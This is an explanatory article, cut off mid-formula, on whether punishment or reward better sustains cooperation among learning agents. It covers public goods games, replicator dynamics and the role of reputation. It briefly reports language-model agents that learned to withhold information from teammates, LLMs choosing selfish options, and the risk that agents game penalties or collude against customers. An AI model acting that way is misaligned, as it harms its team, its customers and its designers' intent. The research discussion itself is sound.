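# Punishing defection or rewarding cooperation in groups of learning agents, and the effect of reputation

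## The question, the games and the incentives

In many groups, each member does best by holding back while the others work, although everyone would be better off if nobody held back. A group can respond by punishing members who hold back or by rewarding those who help. Economists, psychologists and biologists have compared these responses for decades. Evolutionary models suggest that punishment sustains cooperation better than reward when players know something about one another's past. In experiments with people, reward works about as well as punishment when the same people keep meeting. Developers now have a practical reason to ask whether either finding holds for AI agents that learn their behaviour from rewards and penalties, but this is much less clear.

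AI models increasingly work in teams, some of them very large. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Avalon-M1*'s own, smaller system, one language model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and training rewards the whole organisation for the common result. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into parts and works on them in parallel. According to *Avalon-M1*, Kimi's developers trained the coordinating agent but not the workers, partly because it was hard to tell whose work had earned the reward.

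Whoever trains such a team has to decide whom to reward or penalise, and for what. A bad choice can severely hurt the team's performance. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four copies of a small language model. Each copy received one private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in ascending order, so the copies had to share numbers. In one version, each copy was rewarded only for its own correct list, so sending a number helped the others but earned the sender nothing. More and more copies read their messages before sending anything, many eventually stopped sending altogether, and the teams solved 13% of new problems. When every copy earned the same reward for the team's success, the teams solved 93%.

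These were small models on a toy task, with one training run per condition. The conflict came as much from the task as from the reward. In a second task, where any copy could find the exit of a maze alone, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones.

A shared reward has drawbacks, though, and is not always possible. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single reward for the whole team doesn't distinguish between the agents' contributions, so an unhelpful agent gets the same credit as a useful one. Individual rewards are easier to learn from but can bring back the conflict of interest. And nobody can impose a common reward on agents that belong to different owners. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes agents from different providers that buy services from one another and share resources, on a platform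 whose designer may have little control over their objectives. *Cooperative Agents*, a course text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first. In Tewolde's experiments, recent language models consistently chose the selfish option in dilemmas that they played only once.

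### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, here a program, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. In the formal account that Du and colleagues give, the usual aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 today, and at a factor of 0 it counts as nothing. For a language model, the action is the text it produces. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model generates candidate answers and receives one reward for each whole answer,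 based on people's preferences between answers or on a second model that stands in for those preferences. A penalty in this procedure is a lower number that matters only through its effect on the policy, so the agent does not have to dislike it.

In a group, each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies are also changing. An action that worked early in training may stop working later because the others have adapted to it. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from biology. As *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out, most studies of what sustains cooperation have assumed natural selection or social learning. Those processes act on populations and the strategies within them, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its own behaviour from its own experience.

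### The games

Researchers mostly study the problem in a few simple social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

The smallest of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one simple version, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 3. If both cooperate, each finishes with 2 points, and if both defect, each finishes with 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator finishes with −1 and the defector with 3. A player always scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

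The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player starts with a stake and decides how much of it to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. Free riding, or defection, means keeping one's own stake while taking a share of what the others put in. The individual's incentive depends on the return on each unit contributed, which Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, define as the multiplier divided by the number of players. If this return is below 1, a player who thinks only of the current round's earnings should pay in nothing, but if the multiplier is above 1, the group earns the most when everyone pays in their whole stake.

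Take four players with 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. The return is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, so a player who pays in one unit gets 0.4 of it back, and so does each of the other three. If a player pays in *c* and all four together pay in *C*, that player's payoff is

20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*

When all four contribute everything, *C* is 80 and each finishes with 32. When nobody contributes, each keeps 20. When three contribute everything and one free rides, *C* is 60 and every share is 24, so the contributors finish with 24 and the free rider with 44.

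| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor's payoff | Each free rider's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches from contributing to free riding always gains 12 units, because it keeps the 20 it would have contributed and loses only the 8 it would have got back. The other three players lose 8 each. To make free riding unprofitable, an incentive must be worth more than 12 units.

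### Punishing and rewarding other players

Peer punishment means that one agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's. Suppose each unit given up takes 3 units from the target. In the round with one free rider, the three contributors give up 2 units each, so the free rider loses 18 and is left with 26, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. Peer reward means that one agent gives up some of its own payoff to raise another's. For example, a contributor might give up 2 units so that another contributor receives 3.

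Punishment and reward both raise the question of who bears the cost. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps its full 24 units, while each of them finishes with less. Cooperating but leaving the cost of punishing or rewarding to others is called second-order free riding. It recreates the original dilemma, because each agent again gains by leaving a shared cost to others. The rules of most such games also don't specify who deserves punishment. A free rider may spend 2 units to take 6 from a contributor, perhaps to get even for an earlier fine. Researchers who work with people call punishment of cooperators antisocial punishment, while in some simulation papers it is called unjust punishment.

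How well either incentive works may depend on what players know about each other and whether they will meet again. In repeated play, the same identifiable agents meet again, so their actions now have consequences later. Tewolde's example is a supplier who gives reliable service today to keep a valuable customer. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that others can act on, as when new buyers look up a seller's ratings. Repeated play and reputation often go together in daily life, but either can occur without the other. A seller on a large website may never meet the same buyer twice and still depend on its ratings, and two firms may trade for years without anyone else learning how they treat each other.

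### Who applies the incentive

People often describe the choice between punishment and reward as one between "negative" and "positive" reinforcement, which is confusing because in psychology negative reinforcement means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. For example, a car stops beeping when the driver fastens the seat belt, so the driver learns to fasten it. In discussions of AI, most people use "negative reinforcement" to mean a penalty, which a psychologist would call punishment. The terms also don't distinguish between cases where different parties do the penalising or rewarding.

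In one case, the designer punishes or rewards agents through the training signal. A training penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from an agent's reward, and a training bonus is an amount the designer adds. Real systems use both. According to Zarov and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a collaboration bonus and a penalty for slowness on top of the reward for the team's result. Jha and colleagues subtracted up to a quarter of a successful team's reward, in proportion to the text it had produced. They did not penalize failing teams, because a team on course to fail could then have reduced its penalty by quitting early. A penalty teaches agents the easiest way to avoid it, which may not be what the designer intended. Other designers have tried to build social motives into the signal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual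 Cooperation* (2026) lists several attempts, including a penalty for unequal outcomes and a reward for influencing what other agents do. It also warns that rewards are hard to design even for a single agent.

In peer punishment and peer reward, the agents sanction each other. The designer gives them the ability to punish or reward, but they have to learn when to use it, and using it reduces their own payoff. They may learn never to use it, or to use it on the wrong agents.

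An institution is a standing rule or body that fines or pays players according to what they did, so no single player has to decide on a sanction and carry it out. Tewolde describes two arrangements roughly like this. Under a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions. For example, flatmates might agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning. Under mediation, players can delegate their decision to a third party, which chooses for them based on who else has delegated. Instead of fining anyone, a mediator can refuse to cooperate on its clients' behalf unless the other players have also delegated to it.

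An 18-unit deduction is the same to an agent in training whatever its source, but the sources differ in other ways. A training penalty leaves the other agents' payoffs unchanged, while peer punishment reduces them. A designer who can see every action can target a penalty exactly, whereas peers may act on partial information or in retaliation. A training penalty also normally disappears when training ends, while peers and institutions may still be present when the agents are deployed. Evidence that one of these arrangements works is therefore weak evidence about the others.

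### What counts as success

The most common measure is the rate of cooperation, which in the public goods game is the share of their stakes that players pay in. Zarov and colleagues used it when they had versions of Avalon-M1 saved at successive points in training play the game. They had not trained the model on the game. With a punishment stage, the agents contributed 94–97% of their stakes throughout. Without one, contributions peaked at 81% midway through training, fell to 31% and recovered only to about half. Punishment had a large effect on contributions, but this measure leaves out the cost of punishing.

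Welfare is the group's total payoff after the costs and effects of all incentives. In the worked example, three players contribute and one free rides, so the rate of cooperation is 75% and the group total is 116. If the contributors then spend 6 units to take 18 from the free rider, the total falls to 92, the same as with a single contributor and no punishment. If the free rider contributes in every later round and nobody needs to punish again, the group gains 12 units a round and makes up the loss in two rounds. It may never make up the loss if the game is shorter or the punishment continues.

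Alsobay and colleagues found this gap among people. In 320 versions of the public goods game, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the stake but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. Contributions also rose and welfare fell in a follow-up with new versions of the game, though the fall in welfare was smaller and could have been due to chance. Punishment improved welfare considerably in some versions of the game and greatly reduced it in others.

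Rewards can also mislead, because they can raise welfare without any cooperation in the game itself. If giving 1 unit adds 1.5 to the recipient's payoff, two players who only reward each other both gain while contributing nothing to the pool. Welfare also includes only the group's own payoffs. Agents that collude against their customers may therefore score well on both measures, which is why Tewolde argues that evaluators should consider who loses from cooperation as well as who benefits.

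The Avalon-M1 games do not show whether cooperation lasts once the incentive weakens or stops, because they compare groups that could punish throughout with groups that never could. A direct test would let agents learn with the incentive in place, then withdraw it and keep measuring cooperation. The result may depend on whether the agents are still learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes agents whose training ends before deployment from agents that keep learning afterwards. An agent of the first kind can keep cooperating out of what amounts to habit, although it may still react to what it sees the others do. An agent that keeps learning will encounter the 12 units that free riding yields, and can learn to free ride.

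## Evolutionary models of two players, with and without reputation

The claim that punishment sustains cooperation better than reward, and that both need reputation, is easiest to examine in a two-player game with yes-or-no choices. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) analyses such a game. Players copy those who earn more, without planning ahead or working out what is best, and the model shows which strategies spread through a large population as a result.

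### The game and its four strategies

An encounter has two stages. In the first, the players decide at the same time whether to send each other a gift, which costs the giver *c* and is worth *g* to the recipient. Because *g* is larger than *c*, this stage is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each player can punish the other only if the other gave nothing. Punishing costs the punisher γ and takes β from the partner.

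In each cell of the payoff table below, the first number is what the player gets from its decision about giving, and the second is what the partner gets.

| | Partner punishes those who don't give | Partner never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | −*c*, *g* | −*c*, *g* |
| Player doesn't give | −β, −γ | 0, 0 |

Both players take both roles in every encounter, so each of the four strategies specifies whether to give and whether to punish. A punishing cooperator gives, and punishes partners who don't. A plain cooperator gives but never punishes, and a plain defector does neither. A punishing defector gives nothing but punishes partners who also give nothing. Hauert (2005), in *Reward & Punishment*, an online tutorial on the model, calls this last type a bully and notes that it does badly against other bullies.

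Sigmund and colleagues illustrate the game with *c* = 1, *g* = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1. A plain defector that meets a punishing cooperator then receives a gift worth 3 and pays a fine of 2, for a total of 1. The table gives the total payoff of the strategy on the left when it meets each of the others.

| | Punishing cooperator | Plain cooperator | Punishing defector | Plain defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
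| Punishing cooperator | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Plain cooperator | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Punishing defector | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Plain defector | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The fine β has to be larger than *c*. Otherwise a player loses less by paying the fine than by giving, and punishment can't work.

### How strategies spread

Players meet at random in a very large population. Now and then a player compares its average payoff with someone else's. As De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, describe the rule, the player never switches to a strategy that earns less, and it adopts one that earns more with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this gives the replicator equation:

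d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. Suppose 80% are punishing cooperators and 20% are plain defectors. The cooperators earn 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, the defectors earn 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the population average is 1.12. The cooperators' share grows at a rate of 0.8 × (1.2 − 1.12) = 0.064, and the defectors' share shrinks at the same rate.

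Only relative payoffs matter in this equation. A strategy can spread while everyone's payoff falls, as long as the payoffs of those using other strategies fall faster. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused, since nobody can copy it. Sigmund and colleagues therefore add occasional random shocks to the population, which shift the shares slightly and bring missing strategies back.

### Punishment among strangers

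Suppose first that players know nothing about each other and that everyone cooperates and punishes defectors. This population looks safe from defectors, because in every encounter a lone defector saves 1 by not giving but loses 2 to a fine.

The weakness is that a plain cooperator does equally well when everybody gives, because nobody has to punish and both kinds of cooperator earn 2. The replicator equation then leaves their shares unchanged, but random shocks can move them up or down, which biologists call neutral drift.

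Punishing and plain cooperators earn the same only until a few defectors appear. If one player in twenty is replaced with a plain defector in a population of 70% punishing and 30% plain cooperators, the defectors earn 1.52 on average, the punishing cooperators 1.80 and the plain cooperators 1.85. The defectors soon disappear, but by then the plain cooperators have gained a little on the punishers, who lost some of their payoff by driving the defectors out. The same thing happens after the next shock. This second-order free riding works slowly because punishers lose ground only while there are defectors to punish.

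Eventually there are too few punishers. A defector saves *c* in every encounter and loses β only when it meets a punisher, so defecting earns more than plain cooperation once the punishers' share falls below *c*/β, which is one half in this example. If 40% are punishing cooperators and 60% are plain cooperators, and defectors again replace one player in twenty, the defectors earn 2.09 while the plain cooperators still earn 1.85. Defection now spreads until only plain defectors remain. A fine of 4 would lower the critical share to a quarter, but the population would still drift towards it.

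A population of plain defectors can't go back by the same route. Everyone in it earns 0, while a single plain cooperator would earn −1 and a single punishing cooperator −2, because the punisher gives to everybody and also pays to punish everybody. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or Perish?*, describes these as two separate riddles: punishers can't invade a population of defectors, and other cooperators can invade a population of punishers.

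The argument shows where the population ends up but not how soon. If shocks are rare and small, cooperation may last a long time before it collapses.

### Punishment with reputation

Sigmund and colleagues then let players sometimes know how a partner has behaved before. They use two probabilities. With probability μ, a cooperator finds out that its partner doesn't punish and takes advantage of this by not giving. With probability ν, a defector finds out that its partner does punish and gives in order to avoid the fine. The payoffs become:

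| | Partner punishes those who don't give | Partner never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −*c*, *g* | −*c*(1 − μ), *g*(1 − μ) |
| Defector | −(1 − ν)β − ν*c*, −(1 − ν)γ + ν*g* | 0, 0 |

In this version, a cooperator gives by default but cheats when it knows it won't be punished. Oddly, this protects punishment, because plain cooperators miss out on gifts from cooperators who know they don't punish. When everyone cooperates, a plain cooperator earns *g*μ less per encounter than a punishing one, or 0.3 less with *g* = 3 and μ = 0.1. The two types no longer earn the same, so the drift that equal payoffs allowed stops, and the punishers recover between shocks.

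Any μ above zero breaks the tie, but the advantage is slight if μ is tiny. If ν is zero, a punishing cooperator's advantage over a plain one is *g*μ times the share of cooperators, minus γ times the share of defectors. At μ = 0.1, punishers are ahead as long as fewer than about 23% of the population defect. At μ = 0.01, they fall behind whenever more than about 3% defect, and they make up the loss slowly once the defectors have gone.

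The population now has two stable states. If everyone cooperates and punishes, a newcomer that doesn't give loses more in fines than it saves, and one that doesn't punish loses gifts. If everyone defects and nobody punishes, a newcomer that gives or punishes loses more than it gains, provided μ is below 1 and ν is small. Apart from a few exactly balanced cases, every population that starts with all four strategies ends in one of these two states.

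To see which one, consider a population with a share *x* of punishing cooperators and the rest plain defectors, and let μ and ν be so small that they hardly affect the payoffs. The cooperators earn

(*g* − *c*)*x* − (*c* + γ)(1 − *x*)

and the defectors earn

(*g* − β)*x*.

The two are equal when

*x* = (*c* + γ) / (β + γ).

Cooperators win above this share, and defectors win below it. With *c* = 1, γ = 1 and β = 2, punishing cooperators have to make up more than 2/3 of the population. Raising β to 4 lowers the threshold to 2/5. The threshold doesn't depend on the value of the gift, *g*, because both types receive the same gifts from the cooperators. A more valuable gift therefore doesn't make cooperation easier to establish here, but a heavier fine or a smaller loss to the punisher does.

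A larger μ lowers the thresholds slightly. At μ = 0.1 and *g* = 3, they fall from 67% to 59% and from 40% to 37%. Reputation mainly stops the slow loss of punishers once cooperation is in place.

The basin of attraction of a state is the set of starting points that lead to it. Between these two strategies, the cooperative state has the larger basin when the threshold is below one half, which simplifies to

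2*c* < β − γ.

In words, the fine minus the cost of imposing it must be more than twice the cost of a gift. This condition fails when β = 2, since 2 is not less than 1, but holds when β = 4, since 2 is less than 3. Sigmund and colleagues suggest that random shocks will then tend to favour cooperation. But a population of defectors would need a very large shock to reach 40% punishing cooperators. Sigmund acknowledges that the model explains how punishment can last but not how it starts.

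The chance ν matters much less here. It reduces how much punishers lose by fining defectors, because some defectors give instead, but it has no effect in a population where everyone already gives. If μ is zero and ν is small, the drift towards plain cooperators continues as before. In the example, however, once ν exceeds a quarter, a punisher gains more from defectors who give for fear of a fine than it loses by fining the others, and the state where everyone defects is no longer stable.

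Perfect knowledge of who doesn't punish (μ = 1) would also undermine that state. A cooperator would then never give to a non-punisher, so among plain defectors it would behave as they do, and plain cooperators could accumulate by drift. Once they exceed γ/(*g* + γ) of the population, again a quarter, a newly arrived punisher gains more from their gifts than it loses by fining everyone else. With ν at zero, Sigmund and colleagues find that the population eventually reaches the state where everyone cooperates and punishes.

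#### How anyone learns who punishes

If everyone gives, nobody has an occasion to punish, so it is hard to see how players could learn who would. De Silva and Sigmund try to fill this gap in the account by assuming that players who mean to give fail to with probability ε. A player who doesn't punish such a failure then risks becoming known as someone who won't punish.

The lapses also make punishing costly again. With ε = 0.05, a punishing cooperator spends 0.05 per encounter on fines even when everyone intends to cooperate. To make up for this, μ must exceed εγ / ((1 − ε)*g*), or about 1.8% in the example, so a small μ may no longer be enough.

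De Silva and Sigmund calculate μ from the number of earlier encounters in which a player could have let a lapse pass, assuming that other players always learn of it. With an average of one earlier encounter per player, μ is about 4.8% and the cooperative state is stable. With an average of a quarter of an encounter, μ is about 1.2%, and plain defectors take over from any starting mixture of the four strategies. Reputation therefore works only if there is enough past behaviour to judge players by, and in a population of cooperators such behaviour arises only when someone makes a mistake.

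#### The same model with a sum to divide

The punishment model also covers a simple form of the ultimatum game, which economists have often run as an experiment with people. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Sigmund and colleagues allow only a high and a low offer. Making the high offer corresponds to giving, and refusing the low one corresponds to punishing.

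Suppose the offers are 45% and 15% of the sum. The high offer costs the proposer 30 points more than the low one. Refusing the low offer costs the responder 15 points and the proposer 85. The threshold is (30 + 15) / (85 + 15) = 45%, and it equals the high offer for any pair of offers. High offers therefore have the larger basin of attraction whenever they are less than half the sum. They don't increase the pair's total payoff, though, which is the same whichever offer the responder accepts.

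### Reward among strangers

In the reward version, a player who receives a gift can send something back. The recipient then loses γ and the giver gains β. Sigmund and colleagues assume that β is larger than *c*, so that a player gains by giving to a rewarder, and that *g* is larger than γ, so that the rewarder also gains. Here μ is the probability that a cooperator recognises a partner who won't reward and gives nothing, and ν is the probability that a defector recognises a partner who will reward and gives.

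| | Partner rewards gifts | Partner never rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | β − *c*, *g* − γ | −*c*(1 − μ), *g*(1 − μ) |
| Defector | ν(β − *c*), ν(*g* − γ) | 0, 0 |

There are again four strategies: rewarding cooperators, plain cooperators, rewarding defectors and plain defectors. A rewarding defector gives nothing but would repay a gift.

Among strangers, μ and ν are zero. With the same values of *c* = 1, *g* = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1, each player in a population of rewarding cooperators earns 3. A plain cooperator among them earns 4, because it collects the same gifts and rewards without sending any rewards itself. Plain cooperators therefore take over, and everyone's payoff falls to 2. A plain defector now earns 3, because it receives gifts without giving any and loses no reward by doing so. Defectors then take over, and everyone's payoff falls to 0. This is second-order free riding again,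 which *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes as a problem for both rewards and punishment.

With punishment, though, the problem appeared slowly, because punishers lose no payoff once everyone cooperates and there is nobody left to punish. Rewarders must still give up some payoff in every encounter, so players who don't reward gain an advantage over them immediately.

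With reward, the tie occurs among defectors. If nobody gives, nobody has to reward, so rewarding and plain defectors both earn 0 and their shares can drift. If more than *c*/β of the defectors are rewarders, here one half, a newcomer that gives earns a profit and cooperation spreads for a while. Plain cooperators then displace the rewarders, plain defectors displace the plain cooperators, and the population returns to defection with rewarders in the minority. From then on, whenever someone happens to give, rewarders earn less than plain defectors because they reward the giver, so they become rarer still. After enough shocks, almost every population ends up close to universal defection with hardly any rewarders.

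### Reward with reputation

A small ν prevents the population from settling there. Suppose μ and ν are both 0.1 and almost everyone is a plain defector. One partner in ten now recognises a rewarder and gives to it, which earns the rewarder 0.2 per encounter while the others earn nothing. The rest follows step by step:

1. Rewarding defectors spread among the plain defectors, because they attract gifts.
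2. Once most players reward, always giving earns more than giving only to the rewarders one happens to recognise, so rewarding cooperators spread.
3. Once most players give, a plain cooperator saves the cost of rewarding, which is 1, and loses only 0.3 in gifts from players who recognise it. Plain cooperators spread.
4. Once few players reward, giving no longer pays, and plain defectors spread again.

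No population with a single strategy is stable. In some mixed populations, all four strategies earn the same payoff, and in each of these about 22% of players are cooperators and half are rewarders. When μ and ν are 0.01, only about 2% are cooperators.

The population doesn't stay at such a mixture either. Depending on the starting shares, it may spiral towards a mixture, circle around it or spiral outwards. On an outward spiral, nearly everyone uses the same strategy for a long time, then the population switches abruptly to the next strategy in the cycle and stays there even longer. A small shock can turn an outward spiral into an inward one, or the reverse. Sigmund and colleagues find that even the long-run average shares don't settle. In his overview of the model, Hauert concludes that rewards make cooperation much harder to establish and maintain.

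Reputation therefore supports punishment by letting cooperators recognise players who don't punish, and supports reward by letting defectors recognise players who do reward. In both cases it has to work where offering the incentive would otherwise not reduce a player's payoff, because drift can eliminate the incentive there.

### What "works better" means

Sigmund and colleagues conclude that for promoting cooperation, "punishing works much better than rewarding." They show a difference in stability. When reputation is weak, punishment has a stable state in which everyone cooperates, but reward doesn't. They don't compare how well off the populations are.

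A population of rewarding cooperators can earn more than a population of punishing cooperators. In each encounter, punishing cooperators earn *g* − *c* = 2 per player, while rewarding cooperators earn *g* − *c* + β − γ = 3, because each reward is worth more than it costs. Hilbe and Sigmund (2010), who extend the model in *Incentives and Opportunism*, find it surprising that rewarders still lose out to punishers. A higher average payoff doesn't help rewarders, since players copy whoever does better within the population. If a reward only passes money from one player to the other, so that β = γ, the two populations earn the same.

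Payoffs can also be low on the way to the stable state, and a heavier fine lowers them further, although it makes cooperation easier to reach. With β = 2 and punishing cooperators at their threshold of two thirds, everyone earns 0.67. The gifts alone would have brought the average to 1.33, so fines and the cost of imposing them remove half of the gain. With the heavier fine of β = 4 and punishing cooperators at two fifths, everyone earns −0.4, which is less than if nobody gave or punished.

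Punishment's advantage in stability also depends on how much players know about each other. If μ is above γ/*g*, here one third, a player who refuses to reward loses more in gifts than it saves. De Silva and Sigmund show that rewarding cooperators then take over from every mixed starting point, provided that defectors sometimes recognise rewarders too. With μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, for example, reward leads to cooperation from any such start, while punishment still has two stable states and may end in defection. The conclusion that punishment works better therefore applies to populations in which players seldom know each other's record. However, a good public record of who rewards may be hard to build, because a willingness to reward stays hidden when nobody gives, and De Silva and Sigmund consider accidental gifts much less likely than accidental failures to give.

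### The assumptions behind the result

Sanctions in this model never go to the wrong player, so nobody fines a cooperator by mistake or out of spite. Hilbe and Sigmund note that in their version nobody retaliates after a fine. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) drops the assumption of perfect aim in a related model of institutional sanctions, where one number describes how well the sanctions are aimed. When it is positive, a cooperator who meets a defector receives compensation, and when it is negative, the cooperator loses out as well.

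How well sanctions are aimed can have a large effect on cooperation. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −0.5 and the defector gets 1.5, which a sanction of fixed strength cuts to 0.75. With perfectly aimed sanctions, the cooperator's payoff rises to 0.25, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. If the aiming number is −1, the cooperator's payoff falls to −1.25, and cooperation spreads only if more than five sixths of the population already cooperate. Strong but badly aimed punishment can thus sustain cooperation that is already widespread while making it very hard for cooperation to get started.

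The outcome also depends on how players change their strategies. Sigmund and colleagues mention best-reply dynamics, in which a player occasionally switches to whichever strategy would earn the most in the current population, instead of copying someone who earns more. They cite a proof by Berger that the reward game then settles down from almost every starting point. *Best Response Dynamics for Role Games* shows more generally that in cyclic games of this kind, a single equilibrium attracts every path that starts outside the set of equilibria. In the example above, this equilibrium is a mixture of 11% rewarding cooperators, 11% plain cooperators, 39% rewarding defectors and 39% plain defectors. The endless cycling therefore depends on imitation as much as on reward. Sigmund and colleagues point out that few players give at this equilibrium when μ and ν are small, so cooperation gains little.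 A reinforcement learner neither copies its neighbours nor calculates a best reply, so we can't assume that a population of such learners would cycle.

The restriction to yes-or-no choices seems less important, at least for punishment. De Silva and Sigmund simulated the ultimatum game with 1,000 players who could make and demand offers of any size. In each generation, every player played 50 games against random partners, and strategies that earned more became more common in the next. When players were anonymous, offers and demands slowly sank towards zero. When proposers knew which offers a partner had accepted before, and offered no more than the lowest of them, offers and demands rose to just under half of the sum being split. Responders who had accepted low offers kept receiving them, much like the plain cooperators who miss out on gifts.

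Sigmund and colleagues concede that reducing the public goods game to two players may remove something essential. In a pair, a cooperator who recognises a non-punisher can withhold a gift from that player alone. In a larger group, contributions to the pool benefit everyone, so withholding one because of a non-punisher also hurts the punishers.

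## Evolutionary models of larger groups and of both incentives together

In a larger group, the cost of an incentive depends on how many members already cooperate. Whoever rewards cooperation has to pay for every cooperative act, while whoever punishes defection pays only when someone defects. If each reward and each punishment costs 1 unit, the bill for 100 acts is:

| Cooperative acts out of 100 | Cost of rewarding every cooperative act | Cost of punishing every defection |
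|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 95 | 95 | 5 |

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) quotes an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs donations from only 5% of the population can print the donors' names in a programme, but trying to punish the other 95% would be absurd.

Reward therefore takes few resources when used to start cooperation, while punishment takes few when used to maintain it. As cooperation spreads, rewarding takes more resources because there are more cooperators to reward, and the rewards must continue indefinitely. Punishing takes fewer because there are fewer defectors to punish, and eventually the threat alone may be enough.

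These costs fall on whoever applies the incentive, and the effect on the group can be quite different. Suppose, as in the two-player example, that each unit spent gives a cooperator 2 units or takes 2 from a defector. At 95% cooperation, rewarding costs 95 units and gives cooperators 190, so the group gains 95. Punishing costs 5 and takes 10 from defectors, so the group loses 15. Punishment is therefore worse for welfare here, even though it costs less to apply, unless cooperation would fall without it and rewards would be too expensive to sustain.

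### A population that can use both incentives

The cost difference suggests rewarding cooperation first and punishing defection later. Hilbe and Sigmund asked whether a population would make this switch without anyone directing it.

In their model, a coin toss decides which of two players may give and which may respond. The responder can reward a gift, punish a refusal, do both or do neither. With probability μ, the giver knows in advance which of these the responder does. A trusting giver gives unless it knows that the responder does neither. A wary giver gives only if it knows that the responder rewards, punishes or does both. Some givers always give, and others never do. Combining the four types of giver with the four types of responder makes 16 strategies.

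Hilbe and Sigmund illustrate the model with a gift that costs 1 and is worth 4. A reward or punishment costs the responder 2 and changes the giver's payoff by 2. If μ is 0.3, the responder earns:

| | Responder does nothing | Responder rewards gifts | Responder punishes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver is wary | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Giver is trusting | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |

When everyone is wary and nobody rewards or punishes, nobody gives. A newcomer who rewards gifts does better than the rest, because three in ten potential givers recognise the newcomer and give, so rewarders spread. Punishers don't spread, because a newcomer who punishes refusals loses more by punishing the other seven than it gains from the three.

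Once most players reward, trusting givers do better than wary ones. A trusting giver earns 1 from every rewarder, whereas a wary one earns 1 only from the rewarders it recognises, or 0.3 on average. But as trusting givers become common, rewarding becomes unnecessary. A punisher receives the same gifts as a rewarder but gives no rewards, and it never has to punish because nobody refuses it. It earns 4 against the rewarder's 2, so punishers take over. A player who both rewards and punishes receives no more gifts than a punisher but still gives rewards, so it also earns less.

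The population then stays there, because a wary giver among punishers loses 1.7 on average, while a trusting one loses only 1. Trusting givers also do at least as well as players who always give, since they avoid the loss from giving whenever they know that a partner won't punish. The players therefore end up punishing defectors, and they cooperate unless they know that a partner won't punish them for defecting.

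Whether reward is necessary for this depends on how much players know. When μ is above 1/3, punishers can spread among wary givers without reward. In very large populations, cooperation backed by punishment becomes the usual outcome once μ passes 1/3 if players cannot reward, and 1/4 if they can. Below 1/4, some populations cycle, much as they do when reward is the only incentive.

Reward makes the biggest difference when players know nothing about each other (μ = 0). Hilbe and Sigmund simulated this case in populations of 100, where players mostly copied successful strategies but occasionally experimented with a new one. A population in which nobody gave or responded lasted for about 500 experiments before another strategy replaced it, compared with almost 500,000 when players could not reward. Chance alone would produce the smaller number. Being willing to reward doesn't lower a player's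 payoff when nobody gives, so a newcomer with this habit takes over by drift one time in 100, and one experiment in five produces such a newcomer. Nobody is giving yet at that point, so cooperation takes longer than 500 experiments to appear.

The rewarders' defeat in Hilbe and Sigmund's model depends on the assumption that players respond only to gifts and refusals, never to earlier rewards. A punisher among rewarders therefore keeps collecting rewards without returning any. Hilbe and Sigmund acknowledge that in repeated play, partners would feel cheated and stop rewarding the punisher.

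#### Why mistakes help

In a population of cooperators, only occasional failures to give reveal who punishes, as De Silva and Sigmund point out. Surprisingly, it hardly matters how often these failures happen. If failures are half as frequent, a punisher spends half as much on punishing, but lenient players also reveal themselves about half as often. The two effects nearly cancel, and when failures are rare, punishers keep their advantage if

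γ < *g* × *K*

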